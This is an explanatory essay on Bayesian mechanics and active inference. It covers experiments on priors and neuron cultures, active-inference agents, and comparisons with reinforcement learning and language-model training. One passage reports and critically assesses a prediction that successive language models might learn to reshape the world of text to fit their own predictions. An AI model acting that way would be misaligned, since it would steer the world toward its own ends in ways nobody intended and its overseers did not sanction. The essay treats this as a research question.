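"Bayesian mechanics" relates a system's motion to the beliefs that one can read off its internal states. Critics accuse its supporters of confusing the map with the territory by treating features of a scientific model as features of the thing modelled. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) reply in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* that there are two maps. The scientist's map is a probability distribution over all the states of the system and its surroundings, and the system needn't contain it. This map describes a part of the world that itself behaves like a map, because internal states track external ones. In their view, nobody has to assume that the system "is literally performing inference", only that it can be described as if it were.

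Ramstead and colleagues differ from the instrumentalists in also claiming that anything that estimates the parameters of a probability distribution performs a form of Bayesian inference "by mathematical definition". They count a system as estimating when its states are coupled to another system's states and track them. On this definition, the stone whose core temperature tracked the air performs inference too. One can define inference this way, but then saying that brains perform it doesn't explain how they differ from stones, which is the question that divides realists from their critics.

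Ramstead and colleagues' other argument uses the principle of maximum entropy, a method of choosing the most spread-out probability distribution that fits the known facts, so as not to assume anything extra. They argue that a free-energy model is equivalent to a maximum-entropy model, and is therefore the best model an observer can have, given the observer's knowledge. They also expect a system that models its surroundings well to use the same principle. But physicists use maximum entropy to predict the speeds of the molecules in a gas, and its success doesn't show that the gas performs statistical inference. The second half of the argument also starts from "the assumption that systems model their environments", which is the point in dispute.

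In a footnote, they mention stronger positions, on which physical systems literally perform inference. Under one criterion they cite, a process implements a computation if some interpretation map fits its changes. This can't be enough, because the coin counter has many such maps, which attribute different beliefs to it.

### Changing a prior

*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations* suggests that we may say a system has a model if this hypothesis leads to testable predictions we wouldn't otherwise have made. We can test for a prior in this way because Bayes' rule keeps it separate from the likelihood. If an agent really stores a prior, changing it in one task should change the agent's behaviour in every other task that depends on it, by an amount we can calculate beforehand.

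Suppose a person has to point at a target that appears only for a moment. Some views are clear and some are blurred, and the person has practised with both. Let the prior for the target's position have a precision of 1, a clear view a precision of 3 and a blurred view a precision of 1. The experimenter now uses clear views only, and moves the targets 4 cm to the right on average until the person has learned the new prior. For any given clear view, the person should now point 1 cm further right than before, since the prior has a quarter of the total weight. For a blurred view, the prior has half the weight, so the person should point 2 cm further right the first time a blurred target appears. Other kinds of learning would give different results:

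| What the person learned | Shift for clear views | Shift for blurred views |
|---|---|---|
| A new prior | 1 cm | 2 cm |
| A fixed correction, "aim 1 cm further right" | 1 cm | 1 cm |
| A new habit for clear views only | 1 cm | 0 cm |

Experiments on human vision come close to this. People usually assume that light comes from above, so a disc that is brighter at the top looks like a bump. In 2004, Wendy Adams, Erich Graf and Marc Ernst let people touch the shapes they were looking at, and arranged the shapes to fit light from a different direction. The participants' assumption about the light shifted, even in a visual task they had not trained on. This is good evidence that the assumption is not a habit tied to one task, but weaker evidence that the brain stores a probability distribution, because a brain that stored only the usual direction of the light could transfer it in the same way.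 To show that people store a distribution, an experimenter would also have to vary the quality of the evidence, as in the pointing example, and find that people's judgments shift further toward what they expect as the evidence gets worse.

Even a perfect behavioural result could always be explained by a more elaborate set of habits. The case that the agent itself performs Bayesian inference would be much stronger if researchers could also find the prior in the brain, change it directly, and see the predicted shift in several tasks at once.

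### Neurons in a dish

Networks of living neurons in a dish are much easier to record and manipulate than a brain, and two teams have used them to test ideas from the free-energy principle. Kagan and colleagues' DishBrain experiment used cultures of roughly 800,000 cells to play *Pong*. Eight electrodes delivered pulses that depended on the ball's position, and the computer moved the paddle according to the relative activity of two other regions of the culture. If the paddle hit the ball, all eight electrodes gave the same burst at 100 pulses per second for a tenth of a second. If it missed, they gave pulses at random places and times for four seconds. The team reasoned that if neurons act to make their input more predictable, they should learn to hit the ball. The team found that learning over time depended on this structured feedback.

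The result shows that feedback can change how a culture plays, but not that predictability caused the change, because the feedback after a miss also lasted forty times as long as the feedback after a hit and used stronger pulses. A culture might improve if its neurons changed their connections whenever a long disturbance occurred and kept them otherwise, much as in Powers's theory of learning by random change. An experiment could separate these explanations by making the two kinds of feedback equal in length and strength and varying only their predictability. A positive result would support the hypothesis that neurons seek predictable input, but it would not show that they represent probabilities.

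Takuya Isomura and colleagues, including Friston, tested inference more directly in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* (2023). They stimulated cultures of rat cortical neurons through 32 electrodes. Two hidden sources, each on or off, determined the pulses. The first 16 electrodes followed the first source three-quarters of the time and the second source otherwise, and the proportions were reversed for the other 16. When only the first source was on, about 12 of the first 16 electrodes and about 4 of the other 16 gave a pulse. No single electrode was enough to identify which source was on, so a network could separate the sources only by combining many signals. Each of the 100 sessions had 256 such patterns, one per second.

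Over the sessions, some neurons came to respond mainly to the first source and others mainly to the second. The team fitted a network model to the early recordings and translated it into Bayesian terms. In this translation, the connection strengths encode what the network has learned about the sources, and the neurons' firing thresholds encode its prior beliefs about them. Using data from the first ten sessions, the team predicted how the responses and connections would change later, and the predictions agreed well with what happened. The changes also reduced variational free energy under the fitted model. When the team used drugs to make the neurons more or less excitable, the cultures became worse at separating the sources, as expected if the drugs had distorted a prior.

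This prediction about living tissue could have failed. However, Isomura and Friston had already shown mathematically that any network model of a standard kind, in which connections strengthen between neurons that are active together, reduces a quantity identical in form to variational free energy. A neuroscientist could therefore have fitted the same network and made the same predictions without using Bayes' rule, including that a drug which shifts the firing thresholds would disturb the responses. The data support the network model, but they can't support the Bayesian description of it over the equivalent non-Bayesian one.

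The experiment suggests further tests of whether the thresholds encode how often each source is on. If they do, making one source more frequent should shift them by the amount Bayes' rule determines, without any drug. The cultures should also apply the new prior to unfamiliar mixtures of the two sources, and rely on it more when the signals are less reliable.

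## What happens when artificial agents are built on these ideas?

The designer of an active inference program writes its prior and likelihood into the code, so anyone can read the code to check whether the program performs Bayesian inference. The designer also writes the target, which determines the agent's preferences. The open questions are whether agents built this way perform well and which part of the design is responsible.

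### One decision cycle

Suppose a robot with a low battery arrives at two charging bays. One works 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, but the robot doesn't know which is which. A sign points to the better bay, but the robot's camera misreads it one time in five. The program stores these numbers in tables that give the probability of each reading in each state and the effect of each action. A separate table holds the prior preferences: 0.70 for getting a charge, 0.03 for getting none, and 0.09 each for seeing the sign point left, seeing it point right, and seeing a blank wall.

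The agent begins the cycle by updating its belief. The camera reads "left", and Bayes' rule raises the probability that the left bay is better from 0.5 to 0.8.

The program then scores each plan by its expected free energy, G. It predicts, for example, that the left bay will provide a charge with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

| Plan | Preference cost | Information gain | G | Probability of plan |
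|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the left bay | 1.18 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Enter the right bay | 2.69 | 0.25 | 2.44 | 0.13 |
| Read the sign again | 2.41 | 0.13 | 2.28 | 0.15 |
| Look at the wall | 2.41 | 0 | 2.41 | 0.13 |

The last column is each plan's exp(−G) divided by the total for all four plans. The robot then acts on the most probable plan and enters the left bay. If it gets no charge there, the same rule lowers the probability that the left bay is better to 0.31, and the cycle starts again.

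Most agents plan several steps ahead. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, describe a common version in which the agent gives a probability to every possible sequence of actions. For each possible first action, it adds up the probabilities of the sequences that start with it, then takes the action with the highest total. The agent also updates its tables from time to time, and G then includes a further bonus for actions whose results would improve them. Scoring every sequence soon takes a lot of computation, because four possible actions give 256 sequences of four steps but more than a million of ten.

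### A biased prior or a success signal

Reinforcement learning has its own version of planning by inference, called control as inference, which uses the imaginary success signal described earlier. *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) compares it with active inference. Active inference puts the goal into a biased prior over observations, whereas control as inference keeps an unbiased model of the world and encodes the goal by conditioning on the separate success variable.

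The two methods can be compared directly if the reward for an observation is ln c(y), the logarithm of its preferred probability. When part of the world is hidden, control as inference also penalises ambiguity, so the score it minimises for a fixed plan is

C(π) = preference cost + ambiguity

By the formulas given earlier, expected free energy is this score minus the entropy of the predicted observation:

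G(π) = C(π) − H[q(y | π)]

The two methods choose the same plan if every plan leaves the next observation equally uncertain. In a fully visible world where every action has one known result, both collect the most reward. They also tend to agree when preferences are sharp enough to outweigh everything else. Torresan and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Lancelot Da Costa and colleagues that a more elaborate form of active inference planning maximises reward in tasks of finite length.

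At the charging bays, agents using either method choose the left bay. But if both bays were occupied, a control-as-inference agent would look at the wall (score 2.41) rather than the sign (2.91), because the camera sometimes misreads the sign. An active inference agent would read the sign again. A control-as-inference agent could still find the sign useful if it planned further ahead and allowed for what it would do after each reading. Millidge and colleagues conclude that active inference agents explore in a directed way, while control-as-inference agents explore only by keeping their actions varied.

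Other researchers group active inference with control as inference. Imohiosen, Watson and Peters (2020), in *Active Inference or Control as Inference?*, show that active inference can be framed as control as inference with hidden states and a cost defined on observations. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) classifies it as a form of control as inference. Imohiosen and colleagues also wrote in 2020 that active inference had not yet produced practical methods for controlling movement that could compete with the alternatives.

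### Four ways to write the target

Torresan and colleagues tested how much the choice of target matters. Their agents had to cross a three-by-three grid from the top left corner to the bottom right in four moves. They could see which square they were on but had to learn where each action led, and they kept no record of their own actions. Six of the 256 possible sequences of moves reach the goal.

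The team varied the target in two ways. A "hard" target puts nearly all the probability on one square, while a "soft" one spreads it according to distance from the goal. Either kind can also be "shaped", which means it changes at each step to mark out a route. The team trained ten agents with each of the four combinations for 200 episodes.

With hard, shaped targets, every agent reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards. With soft, shaped targets, the agents learned more slowly and some still failed occasionally. Without shaping, success fell sharply around episode 50 and then recovered, and at least 60 per cent of the agents succeeded in most later episodes. Soft targets did slightly better than hard ones here. But the agents without shaping discovered all six routes, whereas the shaped agents settled on one. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the unshaped agents might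 cope better with a blocked path, although they didn't test this.

The failures arise from how these agents score plans, which is partly by risk, the KL divergence from the predicted state to the target. Suppose a hard target gives the goal a probability of 0.92 and each other square 0.01. An agent that has learned a working route predicts that it will spend the first three steps on squares with a target probability of only 0.01. It cannot predict where an unfamiliar sequence of actions leads, so it gives every square an equal probability.

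| Plan | Risk at each step | Total risk | Total cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known route to the goal | 4.61, 4.61, 4.61, 0.08 | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| Unfamiliar sequence | 1.91 at every step | 7.6 | 16.4 |

The unfamiliar sequence scores much better on risk than the route that works. An agent that minimised cross-entropy, and so maximised expected utility, would keep to the known route. Torresan and colleagues describe the effect as an implicit drive to explore. Shaping removes the problem because the target then matches the known route at every step. The agents without shaping succeeded as often as they did partly because they added up probabilities across sequences instead of following the single most probable one.

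The study compares the four kinds of agent only with each other, so it doesn't show whether active inference does better than reinforcement learning. Engineers often claim that active inference needs no explicit reward function. According to *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, this is because the preferred future observations are part of the model. Torresan and colleagues reply, in effect, that somebody still has to choose those preferences, and that this amounts to designing a reward function. Hard and soft targets correspond to sparse and dense rewards, and a shaped target corresponds to the extra rewards that engineers often add to guide a learner. The study's results support their argument, since the same objective produced both perfect and unreliable agents depending on the target.

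### A target learned from experience

An agent can also learn its target. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) trained reinforcement learners without a task reward. Each agent alternates between fitting a probability distribution to what it has experienced and adjusting its behaviour to seek states that are more probable, and so less surprising, under that distribution. The paper reports that such agents learned to play *Tetris* and *Doom*, kept a simulated humanoid from falling, and escaped enemies in a maze. Adding the surprise term to an ordinary task reward also made learning faster.

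These environments are unstable, which helps explain the result. In *Tetris*, blocks keep arriving, so a player who wants the board to stay familiar has to keep clearing rows. If a humanoid has been upright nine-tenths of the time, a reward equal to negative surprisal is −0.11 for staying up and −2.30 for falling. But if it had spent nine-tenths of its time on the floor, the same rule would reward it for staying there, and an agent in a dark room would have no reason to leave. The method therefore works where disruption is constant and the states an agent already occupies are worth preserving. It is an early demonstration that avoiding surprise can produce useful behaviour, but it isn't a test of expected free energy, because the agent gets no reward for gaining information.

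### Ten games in 10,000 steps

For years, researchers tried active inference mostly on small tasks, building a model by hand for each one. *AXIOM* (2025), by a team from the company VERSES and several universities, describes an agent meant to learn many games with one design. The agent's model has four parts. The first groups the pixels of each frame into objects, and the second sorts the objects into types by colour and shape. The third describes motion using simple patterns, such as falling or bouncing, that all the objects share. The fourth learns when an object switches patterns, for example when it comes close to another object or the player presses a button, and predicts the points that follow.

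The model starts small, and the agent adds a component when no existing one explains a new event. The agent also periodically merges components that have become redundant. It learns from one frame at a time by updating probabilities, without storing old frames for replay or using the gradient-based training that deep learning relies on. When it chooses actions, it can weigh the points it expects to score against the information it would gain about its own model.

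The team tested AXIOM on ten simple games, with 10,000 steps of play in each, and reports that it did better than popular deep reinforcement learning methods. But the team also designed the games, and they suit AXIOM because they consist of single-coloured shapes that move smoothly and interact only occasionally, which matches the assumptions built into the model. A deep network has to learn from scratch that a patch of pixels is an object and will probably keep moving. The team acknowledges that it hasn't used AXIOM on the complicated control tasks typical of reinforcement learning research. A stronger test would be for another group to run it on games that weren't chosen with objects in mind.

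One of the team's variations on the agent suggests how much its built-in structure matters. The standard agent learns how close two objects must be before they affect each other. When the team set this distance by hand for each game, the agent scored higher in most of them. The objective was the same, so the improvement came from giving the agent another correct fact about its world.

### Agents with bodily needs

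Homeostatic agents don't need a generative model, because their reward is a fall in drive. For instance, the continuous-time agent built by Laurencon and colleagues senses only how far each bodily variable is from its set point. It has to learn from scratch how its body and surroundings respond to its actions. Severe fatigue forces it to rest. The team reports that, in simulation, it learned behavior that helped it survive.

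Yoshida and Man (2024) asked in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* when such an agent would help another. They modelled an experiment in which capuchin monkeys, separated by a mesh, shared food that only one of them could reach. In the simplest version, each of two agents has high or low energy, and high energy drops to low with a probability of 0.1 per step. One agent, the possessor, can either eat or pass food to its partner. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps.

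Yoshida and Man compared four conditions, with 20 runs of each. In one, the possessor regulated only its own energy. In another, it could also observe the partner's energy. In the third, it couldn't observe the partner, but the partner's drive contributed to its own:

D = D(possessor) + 0.5 × D(partner)

The fourth condition combined observation with this coupling. All the agents learned with the same standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

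Helping appeared only when the agent with the food was coupled to its partner. Uncoupled agents that could see their partner's need rarely passed food, and the runs stayed short. Coupled agents that couldn't see their partner passed food often, whether or not the partner needed it. Coupled agents that could see their partner passed food selectively, when the partner needed it.

The drive in this version is the surprisal of the energy state under a target that assigns probability 0.95 to high energy and 0.05 to low energy, so it is 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. Feeding a hungry partner lowers a coupled possessor's drive by 1.47, and eating when hungry lowers it by 2.94. Without coupling, feeding the partner does not change the possessor's drive. The partner's starvation also ends the run, but this gives a well-fed possessor no incentive to help, because the reward is a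 fall in drive and it can gain nothing by continuing. Coupling therefore comes close to building the helping in by hand. The more informative finding is that observation alone was not enough to produce helping, even though it gave the agent all the information it needed to help.

The same pattern held when the possessor had to carry food along a row of five squares, and when both agents moved freely in a field. In the field, accidents occasionally left an agent unable to move until the other fed it. Without coupling, no agent learned to keep the other alive, even though it might later need the other to rescue it.

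These agents could observe each other's internal states directly, which animals can't do. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, therefore gave each agent an "expression", a set of five numbers that depended on its energy. The possessor learned to decode its own energy from its own expression, then applied the same decoder to its partner's expression. This could work because both agents expressed their states in exactly the same way. The table gives the average number of steps that both agents survived on the row of squares. Where there are two figures, one is for a possessor that observed its partner's expression itself, and the other is for a possessor that observed the energy decoded from it.

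| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 356 and 342 | 368 and 295 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Coupling and observation | 2,625 and 2,812 | 1,125 and 1,182 |

Coupling again made the main difference. With coupling and observation together, training the decoder clearly helped. With coupling alone, the 95 per cent confidence intervals were wide (plus or minus 558 steps with training and 795 without) and overlapped. Yoshida and Man didn't expect an untrained decoder to help at all, and it didn't in the simpler food-sharing task. They suggest continuous energy levels may be responsible, but have not explained the result.

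The 2025 paper extends the earlier study by the same two researchers, so it isn't an independent replication. In both papers, the weight on the partner's drive is fixed at 0.5. At that weight, a hungry possessor gains more by feeding itself first, but a different weight might produce neglect or self-sacrifice.

### The case for robots

De Vries makes the most detailed recent argument for active inference in physical machines. He suggests that a football team of toddlers would probably beat the world champion humanoid robots, and blames part of the gap on how engineers build robots. A typical robot has separate modules for perception, planning, control and learning, each with its own objective and kind of computation. These modules are difficult to connect, and robots often fail at the connections.

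De Vries proposes using a single generative model, laid out as a network called a factor graph. Each node holds one piece of the model, such as how a camera reading depends on a ball's position. Neighbouring nodes exchange messages containing probability estimates, and a node recalculates only when an incoming message changes. Perception, learning and planning all use this message passing.

He argues that this suits the conditions in which robots work. When a deadline arrives, the robot can act on its current beliefs, even if the nodes haven't settled. If a camera fails, only the neighbouring part of the graph is affected at first. A drone with a low battery could exchange fewer messages per second to save power, though its beliefs would be rougher. A car could add or remove parts of its model as other vehicles come and go.

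The paper includes no benchmark comparisons, and its robot football team is only a sketch. De Vries calls the engineering case "largely unvalidated". Researchers have shown most of the claimed advantages only in small experiments and haven't stress-tested them in large, real-time deployments. He adds that the software isn't yet ready for production and that few engineers have the right training. A useful test would compare a robot of this kind with a conventional one on the same hardware while experimenters drained its battery, cut its sensors and shortened its deadlines. The ability to stop computing at any moment, for example, is useful only if the robot's beliefs at that moment are good enough to act on.

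Even a win in that contest wouldn't necessarily be evidence for the free-energy objective. The ability to stop early and tolerate missing data comes from passing messages locally in a graph. An engineer could use the same graph to estimate the state of the world and then choose actions by expected reward instead.

### Where do the gains come from?

The same difficulty affects every comparison between active inference and other methods. Expected free energy is a preference cost minus an information gain, so a reinforcement learner with the same model of the world, a reward of ln c(y) and a bonus equal to the information gain would rank plans identically. If an active inference agent beats a learner that lacks the model or the bonus, the win can't be credited to anything else.

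De Vries could answer that active inference derives the bonus from a single objective, whereas other designers add one and have to choose its weight. But the designer of an active inference agent still sets that weight by choosing how sharp the preferences are. At the fork described earlier, the hungry animal looked at the marker first. Doubling all its utilities makes G 2.74 for looking and 2.56 for entering an arm, so the animal enters an arm without looking. An engineer who wants the agent to look first has to tune the preferences, much as another engineer would tune the bonus.

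The model's structure probably accounts for most of AXIOM's advantage. AXIOM differed from the deep reinforcement learning agents in its model, learning rule and objective, so the comparison can't separate their effects. However, the team's built-in assumptions suit the games, and setting one more of those assumptions by hand usually raised the score. The information bonus should matter more in games where a player has to take extra steps to find something out, as at the fork. To measure its contribution, researchers would have to keep the object model fixed and compare an agent that seeks only points, one that also seeks information, and one that seeks points and adds the same amount of random exploration.

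## How far does the analogy reach agents trained by other methods?

Developers train a large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, to predict text and then usually adjust it with rewards. They don't write a prior preference into it, and no one can simply read the billions of numbers that training produces as a prior or a likelihood. The description in terms of expected states could still fit the training objective, the trained system's behaviour, or the computation it carries out while running.

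Similar behavior doesn't establish that two agents have similar objectives or compute their actions in similar ways. If developers train a chess program only to predict grandmasters' moves, it will behave like a player who wants to win, although winning isn't part of its objective. Its moves alone won't show whether it calculates ahead.

### Prediction without action

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. In the first stage of training, an algorithm adjusts the model to lower the surprisal of the token that comes next in the text. Suppose the model gives "boiling" a probability of 0.2 after "the kettle is", and the text continues with "boiling". The surprisal is 1.61, and an adjustment that raises the probability to 0.25 lowers it to 1.39. Training lowers the average surprisal over the training text, which is the cross-entropy of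 human writing scored by the model.

Training a model on existing text matches the perception half of the free-energy account but not the action half, because the model doesn't choose what it reads next.

When the finished model writes, its output becomes part of its input, so it does influence what it "senses". But the software that runs it usually draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, rather than choosing tokens to keep surprisal low. If one token has a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, drawing them this way gives an average surprisal of 0.61 nats, while always taking the likelier one gives 0.36. Like an agent that stays in a dark room to avoid surprise, a model that minimised surprisal over a long text would do well to repeat one sentence forever.

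### The case for atypical agents

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, argue that language models are active inference agents with one part missing. They treat training as perception and each token in a conversation as a small action. A user may carry out a plan the model wrote, another program may act on its output, or someone may post the output online. Some of these effects reach the public text on which developers train later models, so a language model could, through its output, bring the world of text closer to its predictions.

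Language models lack quick feedback from their actions to their training. When Kulveit and colleagues wrote, developers trained a new base model about once a year, and the results of a model's actions mostly didn't enter that training. The feedback loop would tighten if developers trained on earlier models' outputs, fine-tuned models on their own conversations, or updated them continuously. Kulveit and colleagues predict that if successive models were also similar enough to count as one agent, they would learn to change the world to fit their predictions, even if nobody intended it.

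Kulveit and colleagues use the comparison to explain why language models make things up. They imagine a person whose only sensory input is overheard conversation, which switches every few minutes to other speakers in another year. Such a person would have to treat fantasy and current affairs as equally possible. The researchers suggest presenting training documents in a more stable context and helping the model distinguish its own words from the user's.

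Their prediction about changing the world needs a further step, because a model can affect the world without having an incentive to do so. Suppose people choose a certain phrase over its alternative half the time, while the model chooses it 60 per cent of the time. If the model writes a tenth of all new text, the phrase's share rises to 51 per cent, closer to the model's prediction. But each training step only lowers the surprisal of text that already exists, and doesn't reward earlier outputs for having made that text easier to predict. Continuous updating wouldn't change this by itself. An incentive could arise if developers rewarded models for the predictability of later text, or repeatedly kept whichever model best predicted text it had influenced.

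### Embodied action and tool use

In *Generating meaning* (2024), Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues emphasise that an organism's generative model serves to capture and control the sensory consequences of its own actions, and that the organism tests the model whenever it acts. They argue that this is essential to developing genuine understanding, and that generative AI's passively learned models lack it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the difference is one of degree and may mostly disappear as feedback becomes faster.

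A person who has only read about ice can't test it by pushing a foot across it, but text includes reports of what happened when other people did. In *Shared worlds, shared minds* (Pezzulo, Parr and Friston, 2025), three members of the earlier team allow that a large and varied enough dataset might make agency unnecessary for learning, but worry that a system trained only on human-made data can't go beyond what people know and express.

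Tool-using agents weaken both descriptions. A coding agent changes a program, runs its tests, reads the error message and changes the program again, so its actions alter its observations within seconds. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, describe this in terms of control theory, with the agent's accumulated text as the state, the language model as the regulator and the tool's reply as the feedback. The gap that Kulveit and colleagues identified has therefore closed within a single task, even though the model's weights (the numbers set by training) stay fixed. The agent loses what it has found out when the text is cleared, unless it has saved a note.

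"Passive" also fits a model less well when developers reward it for how it uses tools, because it then learns from the results of its own choices. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes language models that learn to predict the next state of such an agent's environment. They predict the consequences of actions, although the environment consists of text. Tool use doesn't address Pezzulo and colleagues' point about the body, which is that organisms learn what matters to them by sensing their internal condition.

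A closed loop still doesn't make an agent minimise prediction error. Suppose a coding agent correctly predicts that a test will fail. Its prediction error is zero, yet it repairs the program because developers rewarded it for passing tests. One can describe this as active inference by giving "the test passes" a high prior preference, but that only restates the reward.

A loop does not guarantee regulation either. Wang and colleagues describe "feedback blindness", in which a model repeats its old plan without taking account of what the tool returned. They also describe goal drift, in which intermediate results gradually crowd out the original task, and compare it to a failure of homeostasis. Their remedy borrows from Ashby. A fast loop keeps the agent on its current goal, for example by reinserting the original instructions, and a slow loop revises the goal if the fast one keeps failing. This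 is a position paper, so the comparison is a design proposal, not evidence that language models regulate their goals as animals regulate temperature.

### Rewards and the KL penalty

The closest mathematical match is in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to adjust a language model after it has learned to predict text. They train a second model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and its score for an answer x becomes the reward, r(x). If they maximise this reward alone, the optimal model gives all its probability to the highest-scoring answer, and in practice models lose variety and fluency. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*.

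Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. If p0 is the original model and p the adjusted one, training maximises

J(p) = Σ p(x) r(x) − b D( p ‖ p0 )

where b sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best p, define a target distribution

p*(x) = p0(x) exp(r(x)/b) / Z

in which Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for r(x) and substituting the result into J cancels p0 and leaves

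J(p) = b ln Z − b D( p ‖ p* )

The first term doesn't depend on p, and the divergence is zero only when p equals p*, so p* is the optimum. Suppose two possible answers have equal probability under p0 and rewards of 1 and 0, and b is 1. The weights are then 2.72 and 1, which give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27.

| Probability of the better answer | Average reward | KL penalty | J |
|---|---|---|---|
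| 0.50 (original model) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.73 (optimum) | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

With b at 0.1, the optimum gives the better answer a probability of 0.99995. The optimum also depends on the original model. If that model had given the better answer a probability of 0.01, training with b at 1 would raise this to just 0.027.

The target has the form of a Bayesian posterior, with p0 as the prior and exp(r/b) in place of the likelihood. The match extends to free energy. Dividing J by −b gives

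D( p ‖ p0 ) − Σ p(x) r(x)/b

which is complexity minus accuracy, the second way of writing variational free energy. The "evidence" is the imaginary success signal used in planning as inference. This kind of training therefore does reduce a displacement from an expected state, and the expected state combines the original model's habits with the rewards that developers chose.

Korbak and colleagues think the divergence explains why the method works. Training on reward without the penalty makes models degenerate, while some methods that minimise a different divergence get comparable results even though they aren't equivalent to reinforcement learning. But they acknowledge that their account doesn't yet explain why average reward rises roughly with the square root of the divergence from the original model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that, in practice, there is often little difference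 between using an explicit penalty and stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. If training is stopped this way, the formula describes where it would have ended up had it run to completion, which developers may never allow.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) states the same equivalence for an agent's whole sequence of states instead of a single answer. The proof yields the exact posterior only if the agent can produce that distribution. In a world with chance events, the agent generally can't, because the posterior favours lucky sequences, as in the gamble discussed earlier.

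### Who does the updating?

The "update" from p0 to p* takes place during training, when an algorithm changes the model's weights, so it doesn't show that the trained model performs Bayesian inference when it answers a question. The trained model gives the better answer 73 per cent of the time without needing a copy of p0, r or b. Ordinary text prediction could have produced the same probabilities if the better answer had appeared in 73 per cent of the relevant training texts, and an observer with only the finished model couldn't tell which method had produced them.

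Natural selection has the same mathematical form as Bayes' rule. If two strains of bacteria are equally common and one leaves 2.72 times as many descendants as the other, that strain makes up 73 per cent of the next generation. Each strain's old frequency acts as the prior, its number of descendants as the likelihood and its new frequency as the posterior, although the bacteria don't calculate a posterior.

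A running language model might still infer something else, such as the topic of a document from its first few lines. Testing this would require the kind of evidence discussed earlier for human vision. The optimum of the training objective is not evidence for or against it.

### What a capable agent must know

A theorem by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, applies to the finished agent, whatever method trained it. They define a world model as an approximation of the probabilities that each action will lead from one state to another. They prove that an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of goals must have such a model encoded in its policy, the rule that turns its history and goal into an action.

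The agent in the theorem sees the full state of its environment and acts without randomness. The environment has finitely many states, the probabilities of moving between them don't change, at least two actions are available, and every state can be reached from every other. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps or a choice between two such sequences. The agent's failure rate, d, limits how far it can fall short of the best possible agent on any goal. If the best agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time and d is 0.1, this one must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time.

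The proof recovers the agent's model from its choices between either-or goals. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door with probability 0.7. An experimenter gives a robot 100 pulls and two goals, "the door opens more than k times" and "it opens k times or fewer", and the robot must commit to one with its first action. A competent robot picks the first goal when k is 50 and the second when k is 90. It switches when k is near 70, which shows that its policy encodes a probability of about 0.7, even if nothing inside the robot resembles a table of probabilities.

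For a transition with true probability P, the error in the extracted value is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) )

With P at 0.5 and d at 0.1, the bound is 0.75 for goals of two steps, which is too loose to be useful. It falls to 0.075 for 101 steps and 0.0075 for 10,001. An agent therefore needs an accurate model to pursue long goals, even if it often fails. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent pursues only immediate results, its policy may contain no information about the probabilities. Such an agent can succeed by knowing which action is best, without knowing how likely that action is to work.

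They also tried the method on agents that break the theorem's assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents mastered longer goals. *Qwen-AgentWorld* cites the theorem as showing that general-purpose agents need world models. That is a fair summary for agents that meet the theorem's conditions, but language models only partly observe their environments. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partially observed environments.

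The theorem supports only part of the free-energy account. A world model of this kind is one part of a generative model, but the theorem doesn't include a prior preference or require the agent to hold beliefs that it updates by Bayes' rule. Richens and colleagues say they prove that a model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. Their result improves on Conant and Ashby's because under it a policy that always gives the same response doesn't count as a model of the world.

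### Does it matter whose variable it is?

An animal dies if its blood glucose leaves the viability set, but a coding agent doesn't die when its tests fail. In arguing that language models are unlikely to be conscious, Aru, Larkum and Shine (2023) make the related point that a living organism's existence depends on what it does. *From cognitivism to autopoiesis* traces an organism's most important priors to the needs of its body, so that temperature and blood glucose supply the "cost function" that an engineer would otherwise have to choose. On this view, an artificial agent's target is assigned from outside, and calling it an expected state hides the most important difference between the agent and an organism.

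One reply is that a target's origin need not determine how it functions. A healthy pancreas and an automatic insulin pump both respond to high blood glucose. Evolution shaped the pancreas's target and a doctor set the pump's, but to predict the next dose we need only the target, the glucose reading and the rule that connects them. In Virgo and colleagues' theorem, the good set may represent either a designer's specification or a biologist's hypothesis about an organism's evolutionary history, and the proof is the same.

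I think the reply succeeds for questions about regulation, but we can't infer the same things from an artificial system's target as from an animal's. Animals with badly wrong set points tend to leave fewer descendants, so an inherited target is some evidence about what keeps the animal alive. A pump with the wrong target will work flawlessly while it harms its wearer. Artificial agents also face a kind of selection, since developers withdraw versions that perform badly and build on the others. But this selection favours whatever users and developers reward, which may have nothing to do with keeping the agent running.

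Connecting an agent's target to its own operation narrows the gap further, as with a robot that has to keep its battery charged. *The Problem of Meaning* makes the stronger claim that minimising expected free energy could serve as an artificial agent's intrinsic norm, meaning a standard that belongs to the agent and not just to its users. It also considers the objection that such an agent might only be a model of autonomy, and might need a material body to be autonomous. That dispute concerns whether anything can be good or bad for the agent, and people on both sides could make the same predictions about when the robot will recharge.

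### Are homeostatic goals safer?

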